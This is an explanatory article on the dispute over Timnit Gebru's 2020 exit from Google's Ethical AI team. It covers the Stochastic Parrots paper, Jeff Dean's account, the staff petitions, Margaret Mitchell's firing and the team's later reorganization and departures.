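# After Timnit Gebru's Exit from Google: Jeff Dean's Apology, Margaret Mitchell's Firing and the Ethical AI Team

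## How Timnit Gebru came to leave Google

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team from September 2018 until 2 December 2020. The team had about a dozen researchers, who studied the social effects of artificial intelligence. She left after a two-week dispute over a research paper on large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says Google fired her. The dispute became public within hours because she was already one of the best-known critics of bias in AI and one of very few Black women in Google's research division. Over the following months, Google fired her co-lead and their manager resigned.

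### The people and the lines of reporting

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and completed a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. Outside the field, she is known mostly for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, which found that commercial programs for detecting gender in photographs were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She also co-founded Black in AI, a non-profit for Black researchers. The fullest account of her time at Google is *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a WIRED magazine cover story.

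Margaret Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 to work on fairness in AI. The team began a year later, when two colleagues asked her to manage them, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Several women had warned Gebru that Google was a hostile place to work, but she joined anyway because Mitchell offered to share the leadership with her.

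Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran of Google Brain, the main AI laboratory in the Google Research division. They considered him an ally (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). By late 2020 Bengio's manager was Megan Kacholia, a vice-president in Google Research, who reported to Jeff Dean. Dean had built some of the early technology behind Google's search engine and co-founded Google Brain, and he now ran the division of more than 3,000 people. He and Bengio had encouraged Gebru to apply after meeting her at a Black in AI event in December 2017.

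### What the Ethical AI team did

The team published research and advised other parts of Google on their products. Mitchell and Gebru persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists, and the members took some pride in being a more varied group than the rest of the company.

Their best-known product is the model card, which Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators set out in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained AI model. Its writers state what the model is for, when it gives accurate results and where it tends to fail. They also break down the test results by group, because a good average can hide bad performance on, for example, darker-skinned faces. Mitchell's team deliberately picked a bland name and offered the idea around the company. Google's cloud computing division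 adopted it and published cards for services such as face detection. The format then spread well beyond Google, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes some 32,000 model cards.

Google had several other groups working on what it called responsible AI, including some in its research and global affairs divisions. Simonite describes these as more closely tied to the company's business priorities. The Ethical AI team worked on a wider range of questions and had more independence. Its members asked whether some kinds of AI should be off-limits and wrote papers questioning the industry's fixation on building everything at massive scale. That independence also left the team somewhat removed from decisions. It struggled to get engineers for its product work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. In September 2020 she and Gebru learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the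 future of large language models. Two other responsible AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs.

### Friction over diversity

Gebru had been at Google for two months when she joined the walkout of November 2018, in which thousands of employees protested against a reported $90 million exit payment to an executive accused of sexual misconduct. She then wrote to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies, about "toxic men" and the shortage of senior women. Her message led to a meeting with Dean and a human resources representative. At another meeting, she and Mitchell told Dean that managers were shutting women out and placing them below less qualified men. People familiar with the conversation told Bloomberg that Dean disputed that there was a pattern but promised to follow up. Google later promoted Gebru, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors.

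A harassment case did more damage. In late 2018 Gebru and fellow researcher Katherine Heller told their bosses that people at another institution had accused a man in Dean's organisation of sexual harassment. About a month later Dean put the man in charge of a significant new research initiative. Dean did not fire him until July 2019, for "leadership issues", according to Bloomberg's sources. When the man threatened to sue, Google's lawyers suggested that the two women find their own lawyers. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating as soon as it received the reports, and that many of the accounts Bloomberg had been given were inaccurate.

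Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One Google researcher, speaking anonymously, told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and recalled an episode from the summer of 2020, when a man posted an enthusiastic note about a new text-generating system to a list for discussing AI papers. Gebru replied with a warning that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. Others carried on the conversation without mentioning her reply, and she called them out for ignoring her. A heated argument about racism and sexism at work followed. The researcher said people began to avoid her, or certain technical subjects, for fear of being drawn into such arguments. Gebru does not deny that the exchange got heated, but says it was productive because it made people attend to what women at Google were experiencing.

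Gebru complained that managers treated her objections as the problem. She said in August 2020 that when Google was considering her for a management post, people asked whether someone so unhappy could manage others. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) repeats the remark. But she also had support from Dean, who had helped her get promoted that spring, approved new posts for her team and given money to Black in AI. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that until the end she had thought they were "inching forward".

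### The Stochastic Parrots paper

The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru sent a private message to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asking whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and suggested they write it together. She produced an outline within two days, and a month later they submitted the paper to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, according to KVIA's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*. The paper had seven authors, five of whom worked at Google: Gebru, Mitchell and, as VentureBeat reported, the researchers Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran.

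*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) drew on earlier findings, rather than new experiments, to ask whether language models had to keep growing and what the consequences would be. One training procedure it cites emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and the people whom climate change hits first benefit least from software built mainly for English. The training text comes largely from the internet, where some groups write far more than others. The data for one well-known model came from pages linked on Reddit, and two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Collections on this scale are also too big to document, so nobody can properly check what prejudices a model has absorbed. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argued that researchers were putting effort into systems that pass tests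 of language understanding without understanding anything. People still find meaning in fluent text and may assume that someone is accountable for it. The title reflects their view that a language model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning", as a parrot might. They recommended first assessing the environmental impact and financial cost, and collecting only as much data as a team has the budget to document.

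That description follows the published version. Judging by the summary in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, the disputed draft set out the same main risks. It had 128 references. Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring, but its subject was close to Google's core business. BERT, a Google language model that the authors mention more than a dozen times, was by then helping to answer nearly every English-language search.

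Gebru and her co-authors sent the paper to more than thirty researchers for comment, including people who built language models and people likely to disagree. Gebru also told Google's communications staff about it. In a performance review, Dean had advised her to help other teams develop language models in line with the company's AI principles. When she mentioned the paper to him, he wrote back that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The paper also passed publication review, Google's internal check on papers intended for outside conferences, though Dean later disputed that the authors had followed the procedure.

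### From 19 November to 2 December 2020

At about two in the afternoon on Thursday 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, a meeting with Kacholia appeared in Gebru's calendar for half past four that day. Nobody would tell her what it was about. Over video, Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper from the conference or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her until Friday 27 November. What is known of the conversation comes mainly from Gebru, who remembers Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but being vague about why. Simonite could not establish who had made the decision.

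Gebru asked for the objections. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, its unnamed writers proposed no specific changes. They complained that the authors had handled some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture of the technology, and they asserted that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. Google later attributed the secrecy to managers' fear that Gebru would pass the criticisms around the company.

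She spent much of the holiday writing a six-page answer, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", which asked how the authors might revise the paper instead of abandoning it. She sent it to Kacholia on the Friday, with a note saying she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". Kacholia replied on Monday 30 November. As Gebru recounts it, Kacholia did not discuss the six pages and asked her to confirm that she had "either retracted the paper or taken the names of the authors out". Gebru was by then on a road trip across the country. The same day she asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style legal protection for AI ethics researchers, given the "censorship & intimidation" they faced.

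On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process for the future. She told CNN Business, whose report KVIA republished, that she had also asked for meetings with Dean and another executive about the treatment of researchers. If Google refused, she would leave, though not at once. Metz, in *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I*, writes that she would go "after an appropriate amount of time", and Simonite that she would first make sure her team would not be too unsettled. Press accounts of the email agree that her leaving depended on a refusal and would not be immediate, the two points that matter most for the later argument.

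Gebru sent the other email that evening to Brain Women and Allies, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Two colleagues had been writing a document about how few women the organisation had hired that year, about 14% of new staff. "What I want to say is stop writing your documents," Gebru told them, because there was "zero accountability". She wrote that Bengio had hired 39% women and had no incentive to do so. Without naming the paper, she described the sudden meeting, the order to retract and the criticisms she could hear but not read, and asked whether this was normal procedure or happened only to "people like me who are constantly dehumanized". She called her treatment "silencing marginalized voices". She ended by advising her colleagues to work on holding leaders to account and to think about possible outside pressure.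 Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, which she credited with making technology companies report their diversity figures.

Gebru was in a rented flat in Austin, Texas, on the evening of Wednesday 2 December when a message arrived from someone on her team: "You resigned??" Kacholia had already written to the team to say so. Gebru had lost access to her company account, and found Kacholia's answer to her offer in her personal email. She posted the text on Twitter, and it appears at length in Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*. "We cannot agree to #1 and #2 as you are requesting," Kacholia wrote, referring to the conditions. Google respected "your decision to leave Google as a result" and was accepting her resignation. However, "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of the message to the mailing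 list showed "behavior that is inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The resignation would take effect that day. Kacholia therefore treated the offer as a resignation, and gave the other email as her reason for not waiting. (The Los Angeles Times at first attributed this message to Dean, but the sender was Kacholia.)

Gebru replied on Twitter that Dean had fired her for her email to Brain Women and Allies. She said she had not resigned, but had "asked for simple conditions first" and said she would respond after her holiday. Kacholia had bypassed Bengio, who, by Gebru's account, was horrified. Her team stayed up on a video call until four or five in the morning, trying to make sense of what had happened.

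## Dean's account of the departure and the letters against it

On the morning of Thursday 3 December, a few hours after the team's call ended, Jeff Dean emailed Google Research his account of the departure. Platformer published the email, and Dean then posted it online with a note about how Google reviews research. Google declined to comment beyond that statement, so for some days it was the company's only public explanation.

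Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared their paper one day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks for review, and had submitted it "instead of awaiting reviewer feedback". A "cross functional team" had then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. He presented this as routine, saying that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues, but that papers often needed changes and reviewers judged some unsuitable. He said that he and Megan Kacholia had "ultimately made" the decision. According to Dean, Gebru had responded with conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone the two had consulted and the exact feedback. She had said she would otherwise leave, and Google respected "her decision to resign". Dean praised her work, said he felt bad that she had come to see things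 this way, and asked staff to ignore her advice to stop their work on diversity.

Dean defended the review system in a public note. He wrote that Google aimed "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in the rigour of its pre-publication checks. According to Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground*, he added that the company employed many kinds of researchers, some of whom disagreed with one another, and had a strong record of publishing work that "challenges the status quo".

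Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she assumed somebody else had written the email and Dean had sent it. She could not imagine him starting the move against her and was surprised that he had even approved it.

### Whether Gebru resigned

Google had some grounds for calling Gebru's departure a resignation, since she wrote that she would leave if the company refused her conditions, and it did. Jerry Hildenbrand, in Android Central's *Google's latest AI ethics controversy is a product of its own hubris*, thought Google had a right to treat a list of demands as a resignation letter, but that meeting the demands would have made Google better.

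Dean's account does not explain the timing of Gebru's departure. According to Dean, she had said she would "work on an end date", so no date had been set until Kacholia chose one. Kacholia acknowledged, with the phrase "faster than your email reflects", that Gebru had meant to stay for a while, and gave the email to Brain Women and Allies as her reason for the haste. Dean mentioned that email only to regret its effect on diversity work, so a reader who had seen only his account would not have known that Google had cited it as grounds for ending Gebru's employment that day. He also left out Gebru's offer to take her own name off the paper, which would have met part of Kacholia's order.

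People close to the exchange did not see it as a resignation. Mitchell discovered that she had been copied in on Gebru's email but had not realised it was the one Google meant, "because she didn't even mention resignation", as TNW quotes her. Bengio knew of no resignation either, according to Vice. Gebru qualified her first tweet by saying that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired, only that the company would not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately, CTV News reported.

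Vice also reported that under California law, a worker who announces a leaving date counts as fired if the employer then ends the job at once. That does not fit the case exactly, since Gebru had offered to agree on a date but had not named one. Both sides accept that she made a conditional offer to leave later and that Google ended her employment on 2 December without further discussion. "Fired" is therefore the better word for what Google did, even though she might well have resigned some weeks afterwards.

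### The two-week rule

On Monday 7 December the Ethical AI team answered Dean in a letter published by Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 walkouts. The team did not deny that the paper had gone in late. Gebru had submitted it for internal review on 7 October, and Google had approved it the next day. The team argued that lateness was normal and that managers applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily".

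Data from Google's own review system showed that most approvals came just before the deadline and that 41% came after it. The Verge (2020) saw the internal analysis and reported the same numbers. William Fitzgerald, a former Google public relations manager, also cast doubt on Dean's claim.

The 41% figure is good evidence that Google did not usually enforce the two-week review requirement. It is weaker evidence of discrimination, because it does not compare how managers treated late papers by different authors. It also does not show how often Google approved a paper and then ordered its authors to withdraw it, which was the unusual part of Gebru's case.

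Google had an ordinary reason for wanting time to review the paper. Hildenbrand points out that most companies check what their employees publish under the company's name, and that the check lets Google make sure the information is correct and current. A one-day review of a long survey paper could easily miss something, and Dean could fairly say that a proper review had not yet happened.

The late submission may explain why Google reviewed the paper after it had gone to the conference, but not why the authors could not then revise it. If reviewers had needed a fortnight from the approval on 7 October, they would have finished by 21 October. Kacholia gave her order on 19 November, six weeks after the approval. Gebru wrote in her mailing-list email that she had warned the public relations and policy staff about the paper before the authors began writing, and that in two months they had only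 asked her for updates. According to Simonite, she had also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, who said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy.

### The missing research

Dean gave two examples of research he said the paper had ignored. It discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work on reducing it. Simonite reports that Dean repeated the efficiency point so often inside Google that some researchers joked his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three", referring to one of the paper's eight sections.

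MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the draft from Bender, found that it cited several efforts to make language models smaller and cheaper to run, and others to measure their biases. The authors argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. They had therefore considered efficiency, although they may have missed particular papers, none of which Dean named in his email. The draft is a less complete answer to Dean on bias, because measuring a bias is different from reducing it. Bender said she was "very open to seeing what other references we ought to be including". Gebru said specialists in reducing bias were among the researchers who received the draft for comment, and the authors still had a document of replies to work through before they published.

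Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors who hear that they have missed some literature normally add it. Gebru made this point when she told MIT Technology Review, "This is not peer review." A referee points out a missing citation, but here a group of people she could not identify could stop the paper altogether. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Dean's comparison with peer-reviewed journals counts against him, because journals let authors see the criticism and usually let them respond to it.

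The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, so they evidently did not think its gaps were fatal. Their decision does not prove that the draft was complete, and the authors had meant to keep revising it. Other outside readers were mostly puzzled by the controversy. Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020) quotes Julien Cornebise of University College London, who saw the paper in draft, calling it "very solid and well-researched". Another academic told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

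Dean's complaint about efficiency got some support in April 2021 from a paper he co-wrote with David Patterson, Joseph Gonzalez, Quoc Le and others, most of them at Google. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* calculated the energy use of several large models and re-examined the estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide quoted in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Emma Strubell and colleagues had produced that estimate in 2019 for a Google experiment in neural architecture search, in which software tries out many possible designs for a model. (Their estimate for training a version of BERT once was about 650 kilograms.) Patterson and colleagues put the true figure for the search at about 3.2 tonnes, some 88 times lower, because Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than Strubell's group had assumed and, more importantly, because the search had used small stand-in models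 rather than full-sized ones. The paper also found that the choice of model, processor and data centre could together cut emissions by a factor of 100 or more.

That is a serious correction to the paper's most striking number, and it supports Dean's general view that efficiency varies enormously. But it does not vindicate what he wrote in December. It came out four months after his email, so it cannot have been among the "subsequent research" that he said the authors disregarded. It also depended on details of an experiment that Google had run itself. If Google's reviewers knew the number was wrong, they could have told Gebru in November, when she was asking what to change. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training OpenAI's large model GPT-3 had emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure, so the worry about ever larger models did not depend on the one bad estimate.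 Their paper has no bearing on bias, the other half of Dean's complaint.

Many of Google's critics thought the complaint about the literature review was a pretext. One employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had helped organise the Google walkout, told Vice that Google wanted to keep earning money from large language models without making the fundamental changes its ethics researchers might call for. Others suspected that responsible AI teams with closer ties to Google's products resented Gebru's group for moving into their area. Simonite could not establish which of these inferred motives, if any, was the real one. Gebru herself said she was still trying to work out what had happened. Public relations and policy staff had previously watered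 down her team's results by objecting to particular wording, and she had expected the same this time. Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers often raised similar concerns internally, but that authors could usually resolve them with their managers.

### The petition

The protest began before anyone had checked Dean's claims. Google Walkout for Real Change published an open letter, "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru", whose signatories called her exit a "retaliatory firing" and accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship". By the evening of 3 December the letter had over 200 signatures from Google staff and about as many from people outside the company, including many academics, according to KUNC (2020).

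Signatures from Google employees soon passed 1,200, the figure in CJR (2020), and then 1,400. The following week, Vice counted 2,040 employees and 2,658 outside supporters. By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 supporters had signed. The last count, from some time after February 2021, was 2,695 employees and 4,302 supporters from universities, industry and civil society, so nearly everyone who signed had done so within the first two weeks.

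That last count comes from a student petition by the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants, *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, whose signatories pledged not to work for Google until it met the demands of the original letter. There were three:

1. Dean, Kacholia and the others involved in the decision on the paper should meet the Ethical AI team and explain the process by which leadership had "unilaterally rejected" it.
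2. Google should be open with the wider public, including its users and academic researchers, about the decision to order the paper's withdrawal.
3. Google Research should make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". It should greatly strengthen the promises in its published Research Philosophy, support research that furthers Google's AI Principles, and issue clear guidelines on how it would review research and respect its integrity.

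The signatories' three demands all concern the paper and the way Google handles research. They did not ask Google to take Gebru back or apologise to her, which may have made the letter easier to sign for employees who had doubts about her conduct. Simonite found that even some people who thought she had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered Google's response ham-handed. Fortune (2020) reported that Google declined to comment on the letter.

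### The team's demands of 16 December

Gebru's former team went much further. On Wednesday 16 December, after chief executive Sundar Pichai had already apologised to staff and promised a review, Alex Hanna sent a letter to Pichai and other executives on behalf of the Ethical AI team. Several news organisations obtained it, and none of them reported every demand. The fullest account is NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020). More comes from Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, and from Dastin and Dave (2020), in *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*. Between them they report that the team wanted Google to:

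- offer Gebru her job back at a higher level;
- remove Kacholia from the team's chain of management;
- have Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru, and hold Dean and the other executives involved accountable;
- stop calling her departure a resignation;
- explain the dismissal;
- make its reviews of staff papers transparent;
- commit itself publicly to academic integrity, and allow more academic freedom;
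- investigate how it handles employees' complaints about working conditions, such as those Gebru had raised;
- put its leaders through racial literacy training;
- refrain from demoting, firing or otherwise punishing anyone who had supported Gebru.

The team made the demand about Kacholia because of how Gebru was dismissed. They said Kacholia had gone around Bengio and acted "without warning rather than engaging in dialogue". They also objected to the word "resignation", which they called "gaslighting" that had hurt Gebru and Google's Black employees.

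The team was more specific about research freedom than the petition. They wrote that their work "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". Axios thought that researchers inside companies could not realistically expect the freedom they would have at a university. It quoted Cynthia Yeung, who had spent five years at Google and suggested that companies should spell out the trade-off before people take the job. The team answered that an ethics group that could not criticise Google's own products would have little purpose or credibility. They wrote that their work was essential for informing the public about the effects of AI, even when that meant constructive criticism of Google.

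The team asked for protection from retaliation and wrote that Google often marginalised workers "without outright firing them", especially those who had spoken up for colleagues. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, had recently accused Google of illegally firing workers involved in union organising. The organisers of the 2018 walkout had also made a list of demands. Google stopped forcing employees to take workplace claims to private arbitration after the walkout, but two years later most of the other demands remained unmet, Eidelson and Bergen note.

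### The letter from Congress

On the same Wednesday, nine Democrats in Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, published a letter to Pichai. According to Dastin and Dave, they asked about Google's plans to review Gebru's firing and its policies for publishing research. Simonite adds that they questioned Pichai's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

While the paper was still in dispute, Mitchell tried to save it by telling executives that publishing it would strengthen Google's argument that it could police itself.

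## Mitchell's firing, the reorganization under Marian Croak and Bengio's exit

Mitchell could not save the paper. After Gebru left, Mitchell ran the Ethical AI team without a co-lead and publicly criticised Google while still working there. She emailed the company a statement about Gebru's firing and pinned a link to it on her Twitter profile. In it she wrote that the decision seemed to come from "the same underpinnings of racism and sexism" that AI systems tend to absorb.

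Much of the statement is about foresight. Mitchell had set up the team to start from the society people want and work backwards to what researchers should study now. She thought this could work only if people with varied experience took part and felt they belonged. She argued that firing Gebru showed the same lack of foresight that the team was trying to correct in technology. She also blamed the hierarchy, saying that people's incentives count for more the higher their level, which makes a bad idea from the top hard to stop. She objected to Google's "single-blind" review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but not the reverse, and said it was known to enable bias against women. She said Dean and Kacholia should take responsibility and Gebru deserved an apology.

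Mitchell said she and Gebru had both just been promoted to staff research scientist, which they had thought brought "a certain amount of job security". VentureBeat reported that Google put Mitchell under investigation shortly afterwards.

### The script and the locked account

Mitchell had also begun to collect evidence. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had kept notes in her corporate Gmail account on incidents she considered discriminatory, and had written a script to retrieve them. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) cites a source who described scripts that searched her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. In both accounts, she searched her own mail. Some later reports mention only a search of "emails" or "corporate correspondence", which readers could easily take to mean other people's.

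On 19 January 2021 Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to be down. Google confirmed to Axios that it had locked the account. The company said its security systems automatically lock an account when an employee's login may be compromised or when activity on the account breaks a rule about sensitive data. It said the systems had detected the day before that Mitchell's account "had exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". Google called its investigation standard procedure. Gebru wrote that Mitchell expected to be locked out for "at least a few days", according to HRD's *Targeting leaders calls into question Google's commitment to ethics* (2021).

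Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which employees of Google and its parent company had just formed, partly because of what had happened to Gebru. Kahn (2021) reports in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that the union was concerned the lock was retaliation for her activism and her support of Gebru. The timing looked bad because earlier that Tuesday Mitchell had attacked Pichai's planned meeting with the leaders of historically Black colleges, suggesting that a company that keeps alienating Black women could either repair the damage or look for "more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)".

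That tweet probably did not cause the lock, since Google seems to have dated the alarm to the Monday. If software locked the account under a general rule, the lock was probably not retaliation. The dismissal, which people decided on a month later, could still have been retaliation.

### The dismissal

While Google investigated, Mitchell had no access to her email, calendar or any other company system. The company fired her on Friday 19 February, in the fifth week of the investigation. It notified her at her personal email address, according to a tweet by Gebru that The National (2021) reproduces. Dean had apologised to staff that day for how Google handled Gebru's departure, and the company had just told employees that its inquiry into that departure was over, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021).

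Google said its review had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the exfiltration of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". If Google's account is accurate, the violations were serious whatever Mitchell's motive was. Colleagues would have reason to object to their private data leaving the company, and a search for evidence of discrimination would not obviously require business-sensitive documents. Mitchell was also a manager, and a company can reasonably hold managers to a stricter standard.

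Mitchell told VentureBeat only that she was "confused and hurting". On Twitter she wrote that firing Gebru had "created a domino effect of trauma" for her and the team, and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". She later said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's "problematic firing", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. In a press release, her lawyers also linked her dismissal to those concerns. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, accused Google of a double standard. She wrote that people who defend their friends against discrimination "are shown the door", and contrasted this with the company's record on executives accused of sexual misconduct.

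These accounts mostly do not contradict each other, since Google described what Mitchell did with the files and she described her purpose. In her replies quoted in the press, she did not deny moving files out of the company. Both sides may also have been talking partly about the same material, because notes on how managers treated Gebru would contain information about other employees.

Google has not published a list of the files, identified the outside accounts or said which parts of the code of conduct Mitchell broke. In its January statement, it referred to "thousands of files" and external accounts. In February, it mentioned neither the number nor the accounts and instead described the kind of material involved. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google would have fired anyone for this or was glad of a reason to fire her. They would need to know whether the outside accounts belonged to Mitchell,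 a lawyer or someone with no claim to the files, and what Google had done in similar cases with employees who had not criticised it.

### The reorganization under Croak

On Thursday 18 February, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google put her team under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering with more than 200 patents, many of them in technology for making phone calls over the internet. She had been at Google for six years, working on the reliability of its services and on public Wi-Fi for India's railways. Her doctorate was partly in social psychology, with a dissertation on bias between groups and on altruism. She was one of Google's few senior Black executives.

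Croak already knew the dispute well. Gebru had told her about the Stochastic Parrots paper before it began. According to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021), Croak moderated a meeting a few days after Gebru's exit at which Dean and Kacholia faced researchers and the Black Googlers Network, an employee group.

Croak's new "center of expertise" on responsible AI brought together ten teams in Google Research, by VentureBeat's count. Besides the Ethical AI team, it included people who worked on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, and engineers who built fairness tools. Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* (2021) also mentions research on accessibility and health algorithms. Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, later spoke of five or six teams, so people may have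 counted subgroups differently. Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, which met one of the team's December requests. But Croak reported to Dean, so the team still worked under the executive it had wanted Google to hold accountable.

Croak told staff at a meeting that Google had made the change because it wanted managers who could concentrate fully on responsible AI, which had been only a small part of Bengio's job. This reasoning has some merit, since a single organisation under a vice-president might have got the Ethical AI team the engineers it lacked and a place at the September 2020 meeting on language models. Dean told staff that he was not trying to "punish anyone".

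Croak described her approach in an interview with Hejazi Moghadam (2021), published on the company's blog as *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*. She said that most institutions had written their AI principles only in the previous five years, and that the principles were very abstract. People disagreed about what they meant in practice: "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" She found the conflict "polarizing at times" and wanted people to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way". Her model was her earlier work on internet telephony, where she had brought together fast-moving internet engineers and more methodical colleagues. They fought at first, then built a system that could handle billions of calls.

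The disagreement she described does exist, and researchers have to settle on a definition of fairness before they can test for it. But the division at Google that winter came from executives' actions. They had ordered a paper's withdrawal without showing its authors the criticism and had then removed Gebru from the company, which angered her team. More diplomacy among researchers would not have settled who had the power to make those decisions.

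The way Google introduced the change made things worse. Bloomberg broke the news, citing a person familiar with the matter, and several members of the Ethical AI team told VentureBeat they had learned of it from the press. One complained of being "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic. Croak told employees that day that she respected Gebru and called what had happened to her unfortunate. Gebru said she had admired Croak and even confided in her, and that it was "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing what Jeff Dean and his subordinates have done".

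### Bengio's resignation

The reorganization took the Ethical AI team away from Samy Bengio and left him managing other researchers in Google Brain. In a December Facebook post quoted by NBC Boston, he had written that he was stunned and that the company had removed Gebru, whom he managed, without consulting him. He added, "I stand by you, Timnit."

On Tuesday 6 April, Bengio announced that he was resigning and that his last day would be 28 April. He had spent about 14 years at the company and was one of Google Brain's first members. Grant, Eidelson and Bass obtained his farewell email and reported on it in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (2021). Bengio wrote that he was looking forward to his next challenge but that leaving "this wonderful team is really difficult". He said he had learned how hard and how important it was to organise a large group to promote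 "long term ambitious research, exploration, rigor, diversity and inclusion". He did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, and gave "other exciting opportunities" as his reason for leaving. Simonite later reported that he had gone to Apple.

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two firings had influenced Bengio's decision to leave. His Facebook post makes that easy to believe, and he had also just lost part of his job. But he did not give the firings as a reason in the email and did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so it is unclear how much they mattered compared with the appeal of a new job.

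Bengio was the most prominent employee to leave since Gebru's exit. Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, called his departure "a huge loss for Google", and Nicolas Le Roux said Bengio had "created a space where everyone felt welcome".

### Other resignations

At least two engineers had left before Bengio and said publicly that Gebru's departure was a reason. KEYT's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru's exit*, a CNN story, gives their accounts. David Baker, a director of engineering who worked on trust and safety, had been at Google for more than 16 years. In a letter dated 5 January 2021, he said he would leave on 19 January because Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler". He told CNN that he was exhausted from trying to improve the company's culture. He wrote that Google had a few thousand employees and admitted to a diversity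 problem when he joined, and that it still had the problem after hiring more than a hundred thousand people.

Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, announced in early February that he had left Google over its "mistreatment" of Gebru and April Curley. Curley, a Black recruiter, had said in December that Google fired her after she pressed it to hire graduates of historically Black colleges. Google disputed her account of how she left. Kannan said that when he joined the company, he wrote down a "personal red line", which was retaliation against a teammate who stood up for something he believed in. He said both women's exits had crossed it.

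Two members of the Ethical AI team stayed for another year. Alex Hanna's last day was 2 February 2022, and Dylan Baker, a software engineer, planned to leave at the end of that month. Both joined the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had launched on the first anniversary of her exit, and Hanna became its director of research. In a passage White reposted, the institute describes itself as a place for "independent, community-rooted AI research free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". Engadget's *Two more AI ethics researchers follow Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2022) reports that the dismissals had deeply affected both Hanna and Baker and that they wanted to work with Gebru again.

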